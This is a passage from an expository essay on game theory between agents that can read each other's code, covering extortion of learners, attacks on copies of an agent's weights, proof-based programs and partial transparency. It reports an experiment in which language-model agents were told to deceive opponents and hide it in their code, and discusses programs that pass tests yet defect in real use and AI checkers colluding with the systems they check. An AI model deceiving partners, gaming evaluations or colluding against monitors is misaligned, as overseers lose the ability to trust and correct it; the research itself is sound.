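A learner can close this gap by following a stricter standard called no-swap-regret. For each option, it then checks whether another option would have been better in the rounds when it played that one. In the example, Mid would have earned the learner nearly 500 more in the rounds when it played Right. Deng and colleagues prove that nobody can get more than the Stackelberg value per round from a no-swap-regret learner in the long run. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner with only two options, and in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss. The informed player can still get at least that value against any no-regret learner, though, so it keeps the advantage of committing first.

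*Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) and *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) both conclude that finding the best possible way to steer a learner can take an infeasible amount of computing. This gives the learner little protection, because a good way is easier to find, and both tricks above consist of a single switch halfway through.

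### Extorting a player who adapts

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can exploit an adaptive partner without changing its own strategy. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered such strategies in 2012 and published them in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. With the payoffs from the first section, where a player who cooperates loses 1 and the partner gains 3, a simple example is to cooperate with probability 0.6 after the partner cooperates and never after the partner defects.

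If the partner cooperates in a fraction *y* of the rounds, the extortionist cooperates in 0.6*y* of them. In the long run, the average payoffs per round are

partner: 3 × 0.6*y* − *y* = 0.8*y*
extortionist: 3*y* − 0.6*y* = 2.4*y*.

The extortionist gets three times as much as the partner whatever the partner does. A partner that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own average will cooperate more and more, because that average, 0.8*y*, rises with *y*. The partner ends up with 0.8 and the extortionist with 2.4, although both would get 2 if both always cooperated.

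The extortionist can be greedier. If it cooperates with probability 0.4 instead of 0.6, it gets 2.6 from a fully cooperative partner, and the partner gets only 0.2. The extortionist can keep taking more as long as the partner still responds to the small improvement in its own payoff. The partner's source code shows how sensitive its learning is, so the extortionist doesn't have to find this limit by trial and error.

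Press and Dyson note that a partner who understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate, which leaves both players with nothing. The game then resembles an ultimatum, in which one side proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts the split or destroys the whole sum. A partner known to reject any split that gives it less than half has no reason to fear this strategy.

Extortion also fails against the no-regret learners that a seller can lure with free items. Such a learner compares its options while holding the other player's actual moves fixed. Defecting is better by 1 in every round under that comparison, so the learner ends up defecting almost always and the extortionist earns almost nothing. Extortion needs a partner that tracks how its average payoff changes with its own rate of cooperation. An exploiter therefore has to know which kind of learner it is facing to choose the right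 strategy, and it can find out by reading the code.

### Trying offers on a copy

Unlike the attacks so far, offline simulation doesn't require the exploiter to understand anything about the agent. The exploiter runs a copy of the agent privately, as often as it likes.

Suppose an agent is buying a machine and has a secret maximum price, a whole number of pounds between 1 and 1,000. In a live negotiation, a seller who asks too much may lose the sale. A seller with a copy of the agent can first test whether it would pay 500, then try 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so ten trials are enough to find the exact maximum. The seller then asks the real agent for that price once.

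Someone who can simulate the agent can also make escalating threats to a copy until it capitulates, and finding that threshold needs only computing time. The agent can't protect itself by avoiding people who make such threats, because it never sees the threats made to the copy.

This is why handing over a neural network's weights is dangerous even if nobody can interpret them. Suppose each phrasing of a bad offer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting the network to accept. Someone with a single attempt at the real agent will almost certainly fail, but someone who can first try 10,000 phrasings on a copy can expect to find about ten that work, and the chance of finding none is less than one in 20,000. If the network always responds to the same input in the same way, the real agent will accept any of those ten. The weights may therefore be useful to an exploiter even if they are useless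 to a partner that looks for proofs, like DupocBot.

An agent can weaken the attack by making its decision depend on something the copy lacks, such as random numbers drawn when it decides. The exploiter then learns only how often an offer works. But an offer that succeeds in half of the trials will still succeed with the real agent about half the time, so randomness doesn't protect an agent that is often wrong.

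Being simulated can also help an agent. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), by Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, studies games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. It proves that simulation makes better outcomes possible for both players when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. For example, suppose an investor can entrust money to an agent. Both gain 1 if the agent is honest, but if it cheats, the investor loses 1 and the agent gains 2. Without simulation the agent would cheat, so the investor keeps the money and both get 0.

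Suppose the investor can simulate the agent's choice for a fee of 0.1. The players can settle into a pattern in which the agent cheats one time in ten and the investor simulates half the time and trusts blindly the other half. Blind trust earns the investor 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average. Simulating also earns 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, since the investor avoids being cheated but pays the fee. The agent earns 1 by being honest and an average of 1 by cheating, because cheating earns it 2 only when the investor doesn't simulate. Neither player can do better by changing strategy, and both are better off than without simulation.

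Kovařík and his colleagues also show that in some games simulation makes both players worse off. Suppose a visiting team of football robots plays one penalty kick against the home team. Each team earns 1 from ticket sales, and the loser pays the winner 3. If the kicker chooses a side at random and the goalkeeper guesses, each team expects to earn 1. If the home team can predict the kick by running a copy of the kicker with little computation, the visitors expect 1 − 3 = −2, so they don't come and both teams get 0. The home team would have been better off without the code, or if it could prove it didn't have it. Simulation hurts both teams here because the kicker needs to be unpredictable, whereas the investor's agent in the earlier example gains from being predictable.

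### A tournament with visible source code

These arguments assume that exploiters can make good use of code. An early test was a 2013 tournament in which members of LessWrong submitted programs to play a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with each program receiving the other's source code. Alex Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reports that there were 21 entries and each played every other entry once. The programs were written in Scheme and had ten seconds to answer.

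The top three entries, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the other program's code and chose at random. The winner, Margaret Sy's entry, was biased towards defection. Luck affected the scores a lot, so this result is only weak evidence against reading code. Three entries that always cooperated scored 24, 26 and 28 despite behaving identically. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, Sy's entry averaged 34.95 points and fell to third place, and the other two random entries fell to sixth and seventh.

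An entry by a user called Quinn won the repeat with an average score of 37.08. It cooperated with programs that always cooperate, but against all others it waited nine seconds and then defected. Any rival that ran it twice to predict its move exceeded the ten-second limit and scored 0 instead of the 1 point for mutual defection. This attack on a known computing limit lowered rivals' scores but did not raise Quinn's. A more likely reason for the high average is that several entries tested whether a rival would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, and Quinn's entry passed that test before it defected.

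The entry by selbram, which had defected in every match of the original run, came second. Almost all of the programs that cooperated with it would also have cooperated with a program that always defects. So the two best entries did well mainly because other programs read code badly. Not all the entrants were used to Scheme, and one sophisticated program crashed whenever it simulated a rival that ran simulations. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* is therefore better evidence about how hard it was for hobbyists to write such programs than about the way capable agents would treat each other.

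### Language models that write the programs

Language models can now do this programming. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models read strategies by giving them the code of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asking whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. When the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings, it was still right 84.2% of the time, so obscuring code this way is weak protection against such a reader. Models did significantly worse on programs that made random choices.

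Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents, all based on the model Kimi-K2, write programs to play against each other. In each of a match's ten stages, both agents wrote a new program after seeing the other's previous one, and the two programs played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program could read the other's current code during play. Other pairs played the Coin Game, in which players move around a small grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. The researchers ran each pairing ten times.

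Each agent had one of three sets of instructions. Some were told only to maximise their score, and others to do so as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent. A third group was allowed to mislead the opponent wherever it helped. Agents in this group were reminded that the opponent would see their code, and were asked to plan any deception so that the code didn't reveal it.

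The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses in their opponents' programs more often than the others did, and only they regularly wrote programs meant to mislead. They and the plain score-maximisers took moderate advantage of the cooperative agents, but the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents. Another model, GPT-4o, identified the misleading programs by reading each agent's written plan as well as its code, so the count measures attempts to deceive, which may not have fooled an opponent who saw only the code.

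In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent used offline simulation almost exactly as described above. It saw from its opponent's last program that the opponent always headed for a coin by a deterministic rule. It copied that rule into its own program, which tried each possible move, computed the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result. The agent planned to disguise this by reusing the opponent's functions, so that the code would look familiar, and by adding a decoy function that appeared to make the decision, but the finished program contains no decoy.

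Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if more successful types of agent became more common over time. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over completely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents could sustain itself, but so could a population of deceptive ones. The cooperative agents probably succeeded because simple programs resembling tit for tat are nearly the best possible in that game and hard to exploit. The agents discovered this quickly, and their programs became simpler and relied less on reading the other's code. A negotiation over a complicated contract has no such well-known safe strategy.

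The cooperative agents' moderate losses are weak evidence that stronger agents could safely publish their code. Both sides used the same model, so the experiment never tested a strong reader against a much weaker program, where the danger should be greatest. The agents revealed only short Python programs, not the model that wrote them, and they could rewrite the programs after every stage. An agent that revealed its weights would also let the other side predict those rewrites.

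## Which decision procedures can be published without loss

One objection to secrecy is that all these attacks exploit badly designed agents. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to stay secure when the enemy knows exactly how it works. If decision algorithms can meet the same standard, improving the design of an agent that would lose by disclosing its code matters more than keeping the code secret.

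### The method and the key

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for military telegraph ciphers. The second was that a cipher's method must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Only the key, a short value that the correspondents choose and can change, has to stay secret. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* quotes Claude Shannon's blunter version, "The enemy knows the system." According to the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, enemies always learn the method eventually, through mistakes, espionage, capture or reverse engineering. An army can replace a stolen key much faster than it can replace every cipher machine.

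An agent's designer can keep the code private and still follow the principle, which only requires designers to assume that the enemy has the method.

It is less clear what corresponds to the key in a decision algorithm. A buyer could publish its program with a blank where its maximum price belongs, and fill in the number privately. But the maximum price depends on what the goods are worth to the buyer, so the buyer can't pick it at random and change it every day, as correspondents can with a key. The seller also gets a better idea of the maximum price from every offer the buyer refuses, while an attacker learns almost nothing from a wrong guess at a good key. A neural network has no such blank, because its maximum price may depend on thousands of weights that also affect everything else it does, so its owner wouldn't know which ones to withhold.

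Random numbers make a better key, because the agent can draw new ones for each decision and nothing else depends on them. Some programs, including DupocBot, don't need a key.

### Why reading DupocBot doesn't help an exploiter

The proof that DupocBot is unexploitable takes four steps:

1. Suppose that DupocBot cooperates with some program X.
2. Its code allows this only after the search has found a proof of "X cooperates with DupocBot".
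3. The proof system is sound, which means that it proves only true statements.
4. So X cooperates with DupocBot.

DupocBot therefore never cooperates with a program that defects against it. The argument makes no assumption about what X's programmer knew, so it also covers a programmer who has studied DupocBot's code. It also holds for every limit *k* on the length of the proofs that DupocBot considers. If *k* is too small, DupocBot misses chances to cooperate, but its payoff never falls below 0, the same minimum that always defecting guarantees.

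The argument depends on its third step, which requires a proof system that proves nothing false. A system that contains a contradiction can prove any statement, including that a defector will cooperate, so DupocBot might cooperate with a defector. Duclaux and colleagues use ordinary arithmetic plus one axiom about the two actions. These axioms are true of the natural numbers, so the system can't prove anything false.

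### A program that gives the benefit of the doubt

Critch and colleagues also describe DupocBot's mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection:

```
CupodBot_k(other):
    for each string s of at most k characters:
        if s is a valid proof that other(CupodBot_k) = D:
            return D
    return C
```

CupodBot never exploits anyone, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. But any program that defects can exploit it if CupodBot can't prove the defection in *k* characters. If *k* is 10, even a program that always defects can do this, because no proof is that short. A billion characters are enough to prove that such a program defects, but someone who has read the code knows *k* and can try to write a defector that requires a longer proof. When *k* is large, CupodBot even defects against its own copy. A proof that both copies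 defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists and both find it.

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues have now proved this for their proof system, using a symmetry between the two programs. Swapping C and D everywhere in DupocBot's code turns it into CupodBot. In the proof system, C and D stand for the numbers 0 and 1, but which is which is left unspecified, so swapping the letters in a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping them in both programs therefore reverses both programs' actions. When DupocBot plays CupodBot, the swap also turns each program into the other, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot must be the one that defects, because it is unexploitable. It gets 3 and CupodBot gets −1, whatever the value of *k*.

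Neither program finds the proof it is looking for in this match. DupocBot defects because its search fails. CupodBot can't prove within *k* characters that DupocBot's search will fail, so it cooperates by default and loses 1. The safety of a published program thus depends on what it does when it can't prove what the other will do. Critch and colleagues similarly argue that an institution about to reveal its inner workings should consider first moving from policies like CupodBot's to policies like DupocBot's.

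### Eight programs and who exploits them

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when each of eight programs plays every other program and a copy of itself, with a large *k*. The last column of the table lists the programs that defect while the program in that row cooperates.

| Program | How it decides | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | DefectBot, DBot, EBot |
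| DefectBot | Always defects | None |
| TitForTatBot | Does what the opponent does to CooperateBot | OBot |
| DBot | Does the opposite of what the opponent does to DefectBot | DefectBot, TitForTatBot, OBot, EBot, DupocBot* |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | None |
| EBot | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that copies its opponent | TitForTatBot, OBot, DupocBot* |
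| DupocBot | Defects unless it proves that the opponent cooperates | None |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects | DupocBot |

The two starred results depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search for another proof fails, which is an unsolved problem in logic. If short proofs are enough, both pairs cooperate instead.

TitForTatBot loses to OBot because it bases its move on how OBot plays against CooperateBot. OBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with OBot. But OBot defects against TitForTatBot because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot. DupocBot instead checks how its opponent will play against DupocBot itself.

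OBot has the same flaw, although none of the eight programs exploits it. Somebody who has read its code can write a program that cooperates with everyone except OBot. This program passes both of OBot's tests, so OBot cooperates while the program defects. DefectBot and DupocBot are safe against every possible program, whereas OBot is safe only until somebody writes this one. A good record against existing opponents is therefore weak evidence that an agent can publish its code without loss.

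### Which populations can be invaded

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which the eight programs meet at random and those with higher payoffs become more common. In a population of CooperateBots, everyone earns 2. DefectBot, DBot and EBot would each earn 3 there, so any of them can invade. OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots in the same way. But no program earns more than 2 in a population of DupocBots, so none of the others has an advantage.

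The 1,000 populations started with random shares of the eight programs, and all of them ended in full cooperation. DupocBot survived in every population, and CooperateBot and TitForTatBot both survived in 955. These three programs cooperate with each other, so they do equally well once the exploiters are gone.

CooperateBot survives only because of the other two survivors, TitForTatBot and DupocBot. DefectBot earns 3 from each CooperateBot and nothing from the other two, so it averages more than 2 only if CooperateBots make up more than two thirds of the population. OBot earns 2 from a CooperateBot, 3 from a TitForTatBot and 0 from a DupocBot. If two thirds of the population are CooperateBots, OBot does better than the survivors once TitForTatBots exceed two ninths, since 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 2/9 = 2. DupocBots therefore have to make up at least the remaining ninth, which is their smallest share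 in any fully cooperative equilibrium of the eight programs.

Having enough DupocBots around makes CooperateBot's code safe to publish only if partners meet at random. An exploiter that can read everyone's code before choosing a partner will deal only with CooperateBots and earn 3 every time.

### Losing without being exploited

Even an unexploitable program can lose by publishing its code. Duclaux and colleagues consider a "troll" program that cooperates with every program except DupocBot. DupocBot defects in return and both get 0. If the troll hadn't recognised DupocBot's code, both would have cooperated and got 2 each. Barasz and colleagues point out that programs can reward or punish others for any feature of their code, so no program does best against every opponent. They don't expect to meet such programs in practice. This seems reasonable for a single game, because the troll also gives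 up 2, but a company might accept that loss to drive a competitor out of business.

When Duclaux and colleagues added two trolls to the eight programs, one aimed at DupocBot and one at CupodBot, the share of populations that reached full cooperation fell from 100% to 97.5%. It returned to 100% when they also added two more proof-based programs. One of these behaves exactly like DupocBot towards the original eight but has different code, so the troll doesn't recognise it. DupocBot's owner could escape the troll by rewriting the code in the same way, until somebody updated the troll.

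Published code also shows how a program treats third parties. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot to the simpler DupocBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It is unexploitable, and it gets 3 by defecting against CooperateBot, while DupocBot cooperates and gets 2. But TitForTatBot checks how its opponents treat CooperateBot, so it defects against PrudentBot and both get 0. DupocBot gets 2 from TitForTatBot. If CooperateBot and TitForTatBot are equally common, PrudentBot averages 1.5 and DupocBot averages 2.

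### When the coin is the key

DupocBot does not need to keep its code secret because in the Prisoner's Dilemma it can always fall back on defection, which is safe whether or not the other player expects it. Some other games, such as matching pennies, have no such action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If the second player publishes a program that always shows heads, the first can show heads and win every time.

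Suppose that the published program shows heads with probability *p*. The first player expects *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 from showing heads and 1 − 2*p* from showing tails. At *p* = 0.6, it gains 0.2 per round on average by always showing heads. At *p* = 0.5, both choices give 0, so knowing the program doesn't help. In 1928, John von Neumann proved that each player has a mixture like this 50–50 one in every two-player game with finitely many options where one side's gain is the other's loss. The mixture guarantees the same expected payoff whether or not the opponent knows it.

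The outcome of each toss has to stay private until both players have chosen. Many programs calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the seed is in the published code, the other player can compute every toss in advance and win every round. The program should therefore draw its random numbers from a physical source after the other player has received the code. As in Kerckhoffs's arrangement, the method is then public and only the key, here each new toss, is secret.

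The published 50:50 program is safe, but it averages 0 even against a weak opponent. If the opponent always shows heads, for example, the second player could win 1 per round by always showing tails. To do better, the program would have to learn from the opponent's past choices, and an opponent who knew the learning rule could then mislead it.

### When being read is an advantage

In some games, a player does better if the other side can read its program. In Chicken, the standard example, two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or drives straight.

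| | Other swerves | Other drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Drive straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can read the other's program, there is an equilibrium in which each drives straight one time in ten. Swerving then gives 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 on average, and driving straight gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, so neither can gain by changing. A driver who publishes a program that always drives straight gets 1 instead, because the other driver reads it and swerves to get −1 rather than −10.

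Economists call this Stackelberg commitment. Von Stackelberg introduced the model to argue that a firm gains from being able to commit to a level of production (*Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, 2024). The player who commits is called the leader, and the player who responds is called the follower.

A leader can also commit to a mixture. Suppose a tax office can inspect a taxpayer at a cost of 1. Cheating costs the office 5 if it doesn't inspect and nothing more if it does. The taxpayer gains 1 by cheating undetected, loses 4 if caught and gets 0 by being honest. If the office keeps its policy secret, in equilibrium it inspects 20% of the time and the taxpayer cheats 20% of the time. The office then loses 1 on average, whether it inspects or not.

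Now suppose the office publishes a program that inspects at random 21% of the time. Cheating gives the taxpayer 0.79 − 0.21 × 4 = −0.05 on average, so the taxpayer is honest and the office loses only 0.21. A secret policy couldn't achieve this, because an office that expected honesty would save money by not inspecting, and a taxpayer who anticipated that would cheat. The published program inspects even when the office expects honesty. As in matching pennies, the office must keep the individual draws secret, or the taxpayer will cheat whenever no inspection is due.

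Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that leaders benefit in this way quite generally. The payoffs a leader can get are, as a set, at least as high as its payoffs in the same game without commitment, both in the Nash equilibria and in the correlated equilibria, where a trusted go-between privately recommends an action to each player. For Nash equilibria, this is because a leader can always publish its strategy from the equilibrium it likes best, and the other player's equilibrium choice is still a best reply. If several replies are equally good for the follower, the leader can usually make the one it wants strictly better with a small change, such as inspecting 21% of the time instead of 20%.

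*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, except in degenerate games, if the best strategy to commit to is a single action, then that action and the follower's best reply are already a Nash equilibrium. The driver who publishes "always drive straight" therefore only secures the equilibrium he prefers, while the tax office, by publishing a mixture, reaches a result that isn't an equilibrium without publication.

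These results assume that the leader chose its policy knowing that the follower would read it. Suppose a driver's program always swerves, and he meant to keep it private. Other drivers expect him to drive straight one time in ten, so they also drive straight one time in ten, and he averages −0.1. If his code leaks, they drive straight every time and he gets −1. The theorem doesn't rule out this loss, because it compares the payoff from the best policy for being read with the payoff in an equilibrium without commitment. Most existing agents are in his position, since their designers didn't write them to be read by opponents.

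The leader must also be free to commit to any strategy, including mixed ones. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* finds that a leader who can only commit to choosing from certain sets of actions may get less than its lowest payoff without commitment.

Finally, one player has to follow the other, but von Stengel notes that both may want to move first or both may want to move second. In Chicken, both want to move first, which can start a commitment race. Two shops setting prices may both prefer to move second, because the one that sees the other's price can undercut it. A shop may therefore gain by publishing its pricing program but gain more if its rival publishes first.

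### When the reader chooses the next game

The proof that DupocBot is unexploitable covers only the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its code doesn't refer to payoffs, so DupocBot applies the same rule to any game with actions called C and D. An exploiter who can choose the next game could offer one in which mutual cooperation gives DupocBot −5 and the exploiter 5, and every other outcome gives both players 0. The exploiter submits a program that always cooperates, and DupocBot proves this, cooperates and loses 5. The guarantee that DupocBot never cooperates with a defector still holds, but it doesn't prevent this loss.

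A better program would read the payoffs first and choose the strategy with the best worst case, so it would defect in the exploiter's game. But someone who chooses the games can pick one in which even the best worst case is bad. In Clifton's threat game, for example, a program that follows this rule gives in, and its safety in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not deter the threat.

Bargaining raises a similar difficulty. Barasz and colleagues note that programs like theirs turn any other game they play with each other into a coordination or bargaining problem, which the programs have no way to solve. Suppose two agents can split 10 if they agree on how, and otherwise get nothing. An agent that publishes "I accept anything from 1 upwards" will get 1. It would do better to publish "I accept nothing below 6", unless the other agent has published the same demand, in which case both get nothing. The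 first program is clearly worse to publish, although neither is exploitable in the Prisoner's Dilemma sense, since this game has no defection.

### Programs that only approximate the proof

The guarantee also applies only to an agent that runs exactly the program in the proof. DupocBot's search is so slow that Duclaux and colleagues proved what their programs would do instead of running them. A usable agent would need a faster method, such as a neural network that predicts whether the opponent will cooperate.

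Suppose such a network recognises 99% of defectors and defects against them. A defector picked at random then earns 3 one time in a hundred and otherwise 0, for an average of 0.03, so defecting seems like a poor choice. But someone with a copy of the network can test defectors against it offline until they find one it misclassifies as a cooperator, and then submit that one. A proof would prevent this by ruling out every exception.

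People can also be wrong about very short programs. Critch and colleagues describe DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. They ask what it does against a program that always cooperates, label the question easy, and answer that both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, for large enough *k*, DIMCID defects against every program. A proof that DIMCID defects would also establish "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the first half of that statement would be false. DIMCID would find this proof and defect. Since a proof that it defects would make it defect, Löb's theorem implies that it does defect. Anyone who had published DIMCID in 2022 as a sign of goodwill would have published a program that always defects.

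## Revealing less, or revealing only on conditions

An agent that publishes its source code reveals its capitulation threshold, its computing limit and many other details irrelevant to whether it will cooperate. It would lose less if it could reveal only what its partner needs to know. That minimum depends on what the partner needs to detect a defector, and sometimes on whether the partner also needs a private fact. For now, we assume that whatever an agent discloses is true.

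### Programs that receive a belief instead of code

Duclaux and colleagues model partial transparency by letting the players choose from a fixed list of programs that both of them know. Each program receives a belief about its partner instead of the partner's code. The belief assigns a probability to every program on the list. For example, DupocBot might receive the belief "70% DupocBot, 20% TitForTatBot, 10% DefectBot". A rule called a transparency map determines what belief a program's partner receives about it. If every program produces the same belief, the partner learns nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing an action in the original game. If each program produces a belief that assigns probability 1 to that program, the partner learns as much as it would from published code.

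The programs then need a rule for acting on a belief. In Duclaux and colleagues' version, a program works out what it would do against each program on the list and adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total is at least its caution, a number between 0 and 1. In the example, DupocBot can prove that DupocBot and TitForTatBot cooperate with it, so the total is 0.9. With a caution of 0.8 it cooperates, and with a caution of 0.95 it defects.

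DupocBot loses its guarantee under this rule. With full transparency, it cooperates only after proving that its actual opponent cooperates. Now it proves things about programs that might be its opponent, and the actual opponent may be the DefectBot that had a 10% probability in its belief. DupocBot then cooperates and gets −1. A caution of 1 prevents this as long as the belief never rules out the true program, because DupocBot must then prove that every remaining candidate cooperates. But each proof assumes that the candidate is certain it is facing DupocBot, while a real opponent also receives an uncertain belief and may defect because of it.

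### Changes that a partner cannot see

A belief can support cooperation only if it changes when a player switches to a program that defects. An undetectable deviation is a change in what a program does that leaves what its partner observes unchanged. By Duclaux and colleagues' definition, a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program *p* it might submit, every belief *μ* its program might receive and every action *x*, there is a program *p*′ on the list such that

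- the partner receives the same belief about *p*′ as about *p*, and
- *p*′ plays *x* when it receives *μ*.

If both players have undetectable deviations, only the equilibria of the original game remain. This covers equilibria in which neither player randomises, and the proof is short:

1. Take a program equilibrium in which player 1's program plays *a* and player 2's program plays *b*. Suppose that player 1 would earn more by playing *x* against *b*.
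2. Player 1 can switch to a program that looks the same to player 2 and plays *x* on the belief it receives. That belief depends only on player 2's program, so the switch doesn't affect it.
3. Player 2's program also receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*.
4. Player 1 therefore gains by switching, which contradicts the assumption that this was an equilibrium.

So *a* must be a best reply to *b*, and by the same argument *b* is a best reply to *a*. The two actions are then a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, every Nash equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium when players submit programs, because each player can submit a program that ignores its input and always plays that player's equilibrium action.

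In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection, no matter how much else the partner learns. A company could show its partner 99% of its program, and cooperation would still be impossible if the hidden 1% could make any version of the program defect.

Duclaux and colleagues give the example of black-box testing, in which the partner sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs. A player can submit a program that responds perfectly to all of them but behaves differently on other inputs. Testing therefore deters defection only if the program can't distinguish the real interaction from a test, a difficulty that people who evaluate AI systems also face. Suppose a partner can hide the real interaction among 1,000 realistic tests. A program that defects at random one time in a hundred then passes every test with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. But if the real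 interaction contains something the tests lack, such as a working bank account number, a program can pass every test and still be certain to defect in the real interaction.

Testing may also reveal more than cooperation requires. A partner that chooses the test inputs can see how the agent responds to threats and bad offers, and so gain many of the benefits of offline simulation without seeing the code. An agent that agrees to be tested should therefore restrict the inputs to the game at hand.

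### How much transparency eight programs need

Many signals reveal something about a program's behaviour without identifying it. To study these, Duclaux and colleagues returned to their eight programs and gave each a belief in which programs similar to the actual partner had higher probabilities. They measured similarity in two ways:

- Behavioural signals count how many of the eight programs two programs would treat differently. CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, for example, differ in how they treat DefectBot, DBot and EBot, so their distance is 3.
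- Syntactic signals count how many edits it takes to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program.

They define transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the partner's identity that the signal removes on average. If all eight programs are equally likely, the uncertainty is log₂ 8 = 3 bits, which means three yes-or-no questions would identify the partner. At a transparency of 0.48, the signal removes 1.44 of those bits on average. For each kind of signal, they tried 101 levels of transparency, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and nine levels of caution. For each combination, they computed the equilibria and simulated populations in which more successful programs spread.

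Cooperation appears abruptly as transparency rises. With behavioural signals and caution at 0.8, both players defect in every equilibrium when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation is possible in equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches such an equilibrium. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium.

| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
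|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation remains possible at every level of transparency above the threshold. Below it, populations end in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where they cycle and both players cooperate about 20% of the time. These results assume that DupocBot defects in its two unsettled matches, against DBot and EBot. If it cooperates in them, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but for the more cautious programs cooperation can also appear at low transparency and disappear as transparency rises.

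Greater caution thus means less privacy. Programs that require 90% confidence before they cooperate must reveal several times as much as programs that require 50%, and programs that require certainty must reveal everything.

However, the thresholds depend on the signals used, and a better-chosen signal can allow cooperation while revealing much less. For example, a signal that reveals only whether a program is DupocBot or one of the other seven removes about 18% of the uncertainty, but two DupocBots that receive it cooperate even at caution 1. If one player switches to another program, the other player's DupocBot can no longer rule out DefectBot, so it defects.

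The thresholds may also be too optimistic, because nobody wrote the eight programs to fool the signals. An exploiter could copy a cooperative program and add one line that makes it defect against DupocBot. The copy would have nearly the same structure as the original and would treat the other seven programs the same way. The more such imitations the list contains, the closer the players come to having undetectable deviations, and the more transparency cooperation would probably need.

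Duclaux and colleagues have a reason to want less cooperation, because some AI safety methods rely on one system to check another, and cooperation between the two would be collusion. A designer of such a method can use the thresholds to see how much the systems can learn about each other before collusion becomes an equilibrium, at least in this small model.

### Cooperation from a single number

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), by Caspar Oesterheld and four colleagues, reduces what the agents reveal to one number measuring how differently their programs make the present decision. A trusted third party might compute it, or the agents might know that they come from the same code base.

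Their main example uses the payoffs from the first section, apart from a constant. Each player submits a limit *θ*, and its program cooperates if the difference it observes is at most *θ*. That difference is |*θ*₁ − *θ*₂| plus a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player.

If both players choose a limit of 1, the observed difference never exceeds it, so both always cooperate and earn 2. Suppose that one player lowers its limit to 1 − *x*, with *x* at most one half. Both programs now observe a difference that is larger by *x*, so the partner cooperates with probability 1 − *x*. The player who switched has also lowered its own limit, so it cooperates with probability 1 − 2*x*. Since the partner's cooperation is worth 3 and one's own costs 1, this player earns

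3(1 − *x*) − (1 − 2*x*) = 2 − *x*.

A program that lowers its limit saves something by defecting more often, but loses more because its partner also defects more often. If it lowers its limit by more than one half, it always defects and earns 3(1 − *x*), which is less than 1.5. Raising the limit doesn't help either, because this also makes the programs less similar. It is therefore an equilibrium for both programs to set their limit to 1.

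Any other limit between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium if both players choose it. If both choose 0.5, for example, each cooperates half the time and earns 1. The equilibria also depend on the kind of noise. If a partner's cooperation is worth only 2 and the random numbers follow a bell curve, no equilibrium limit is above the peak of the curve, so even identical programs cooperate at most half the time.

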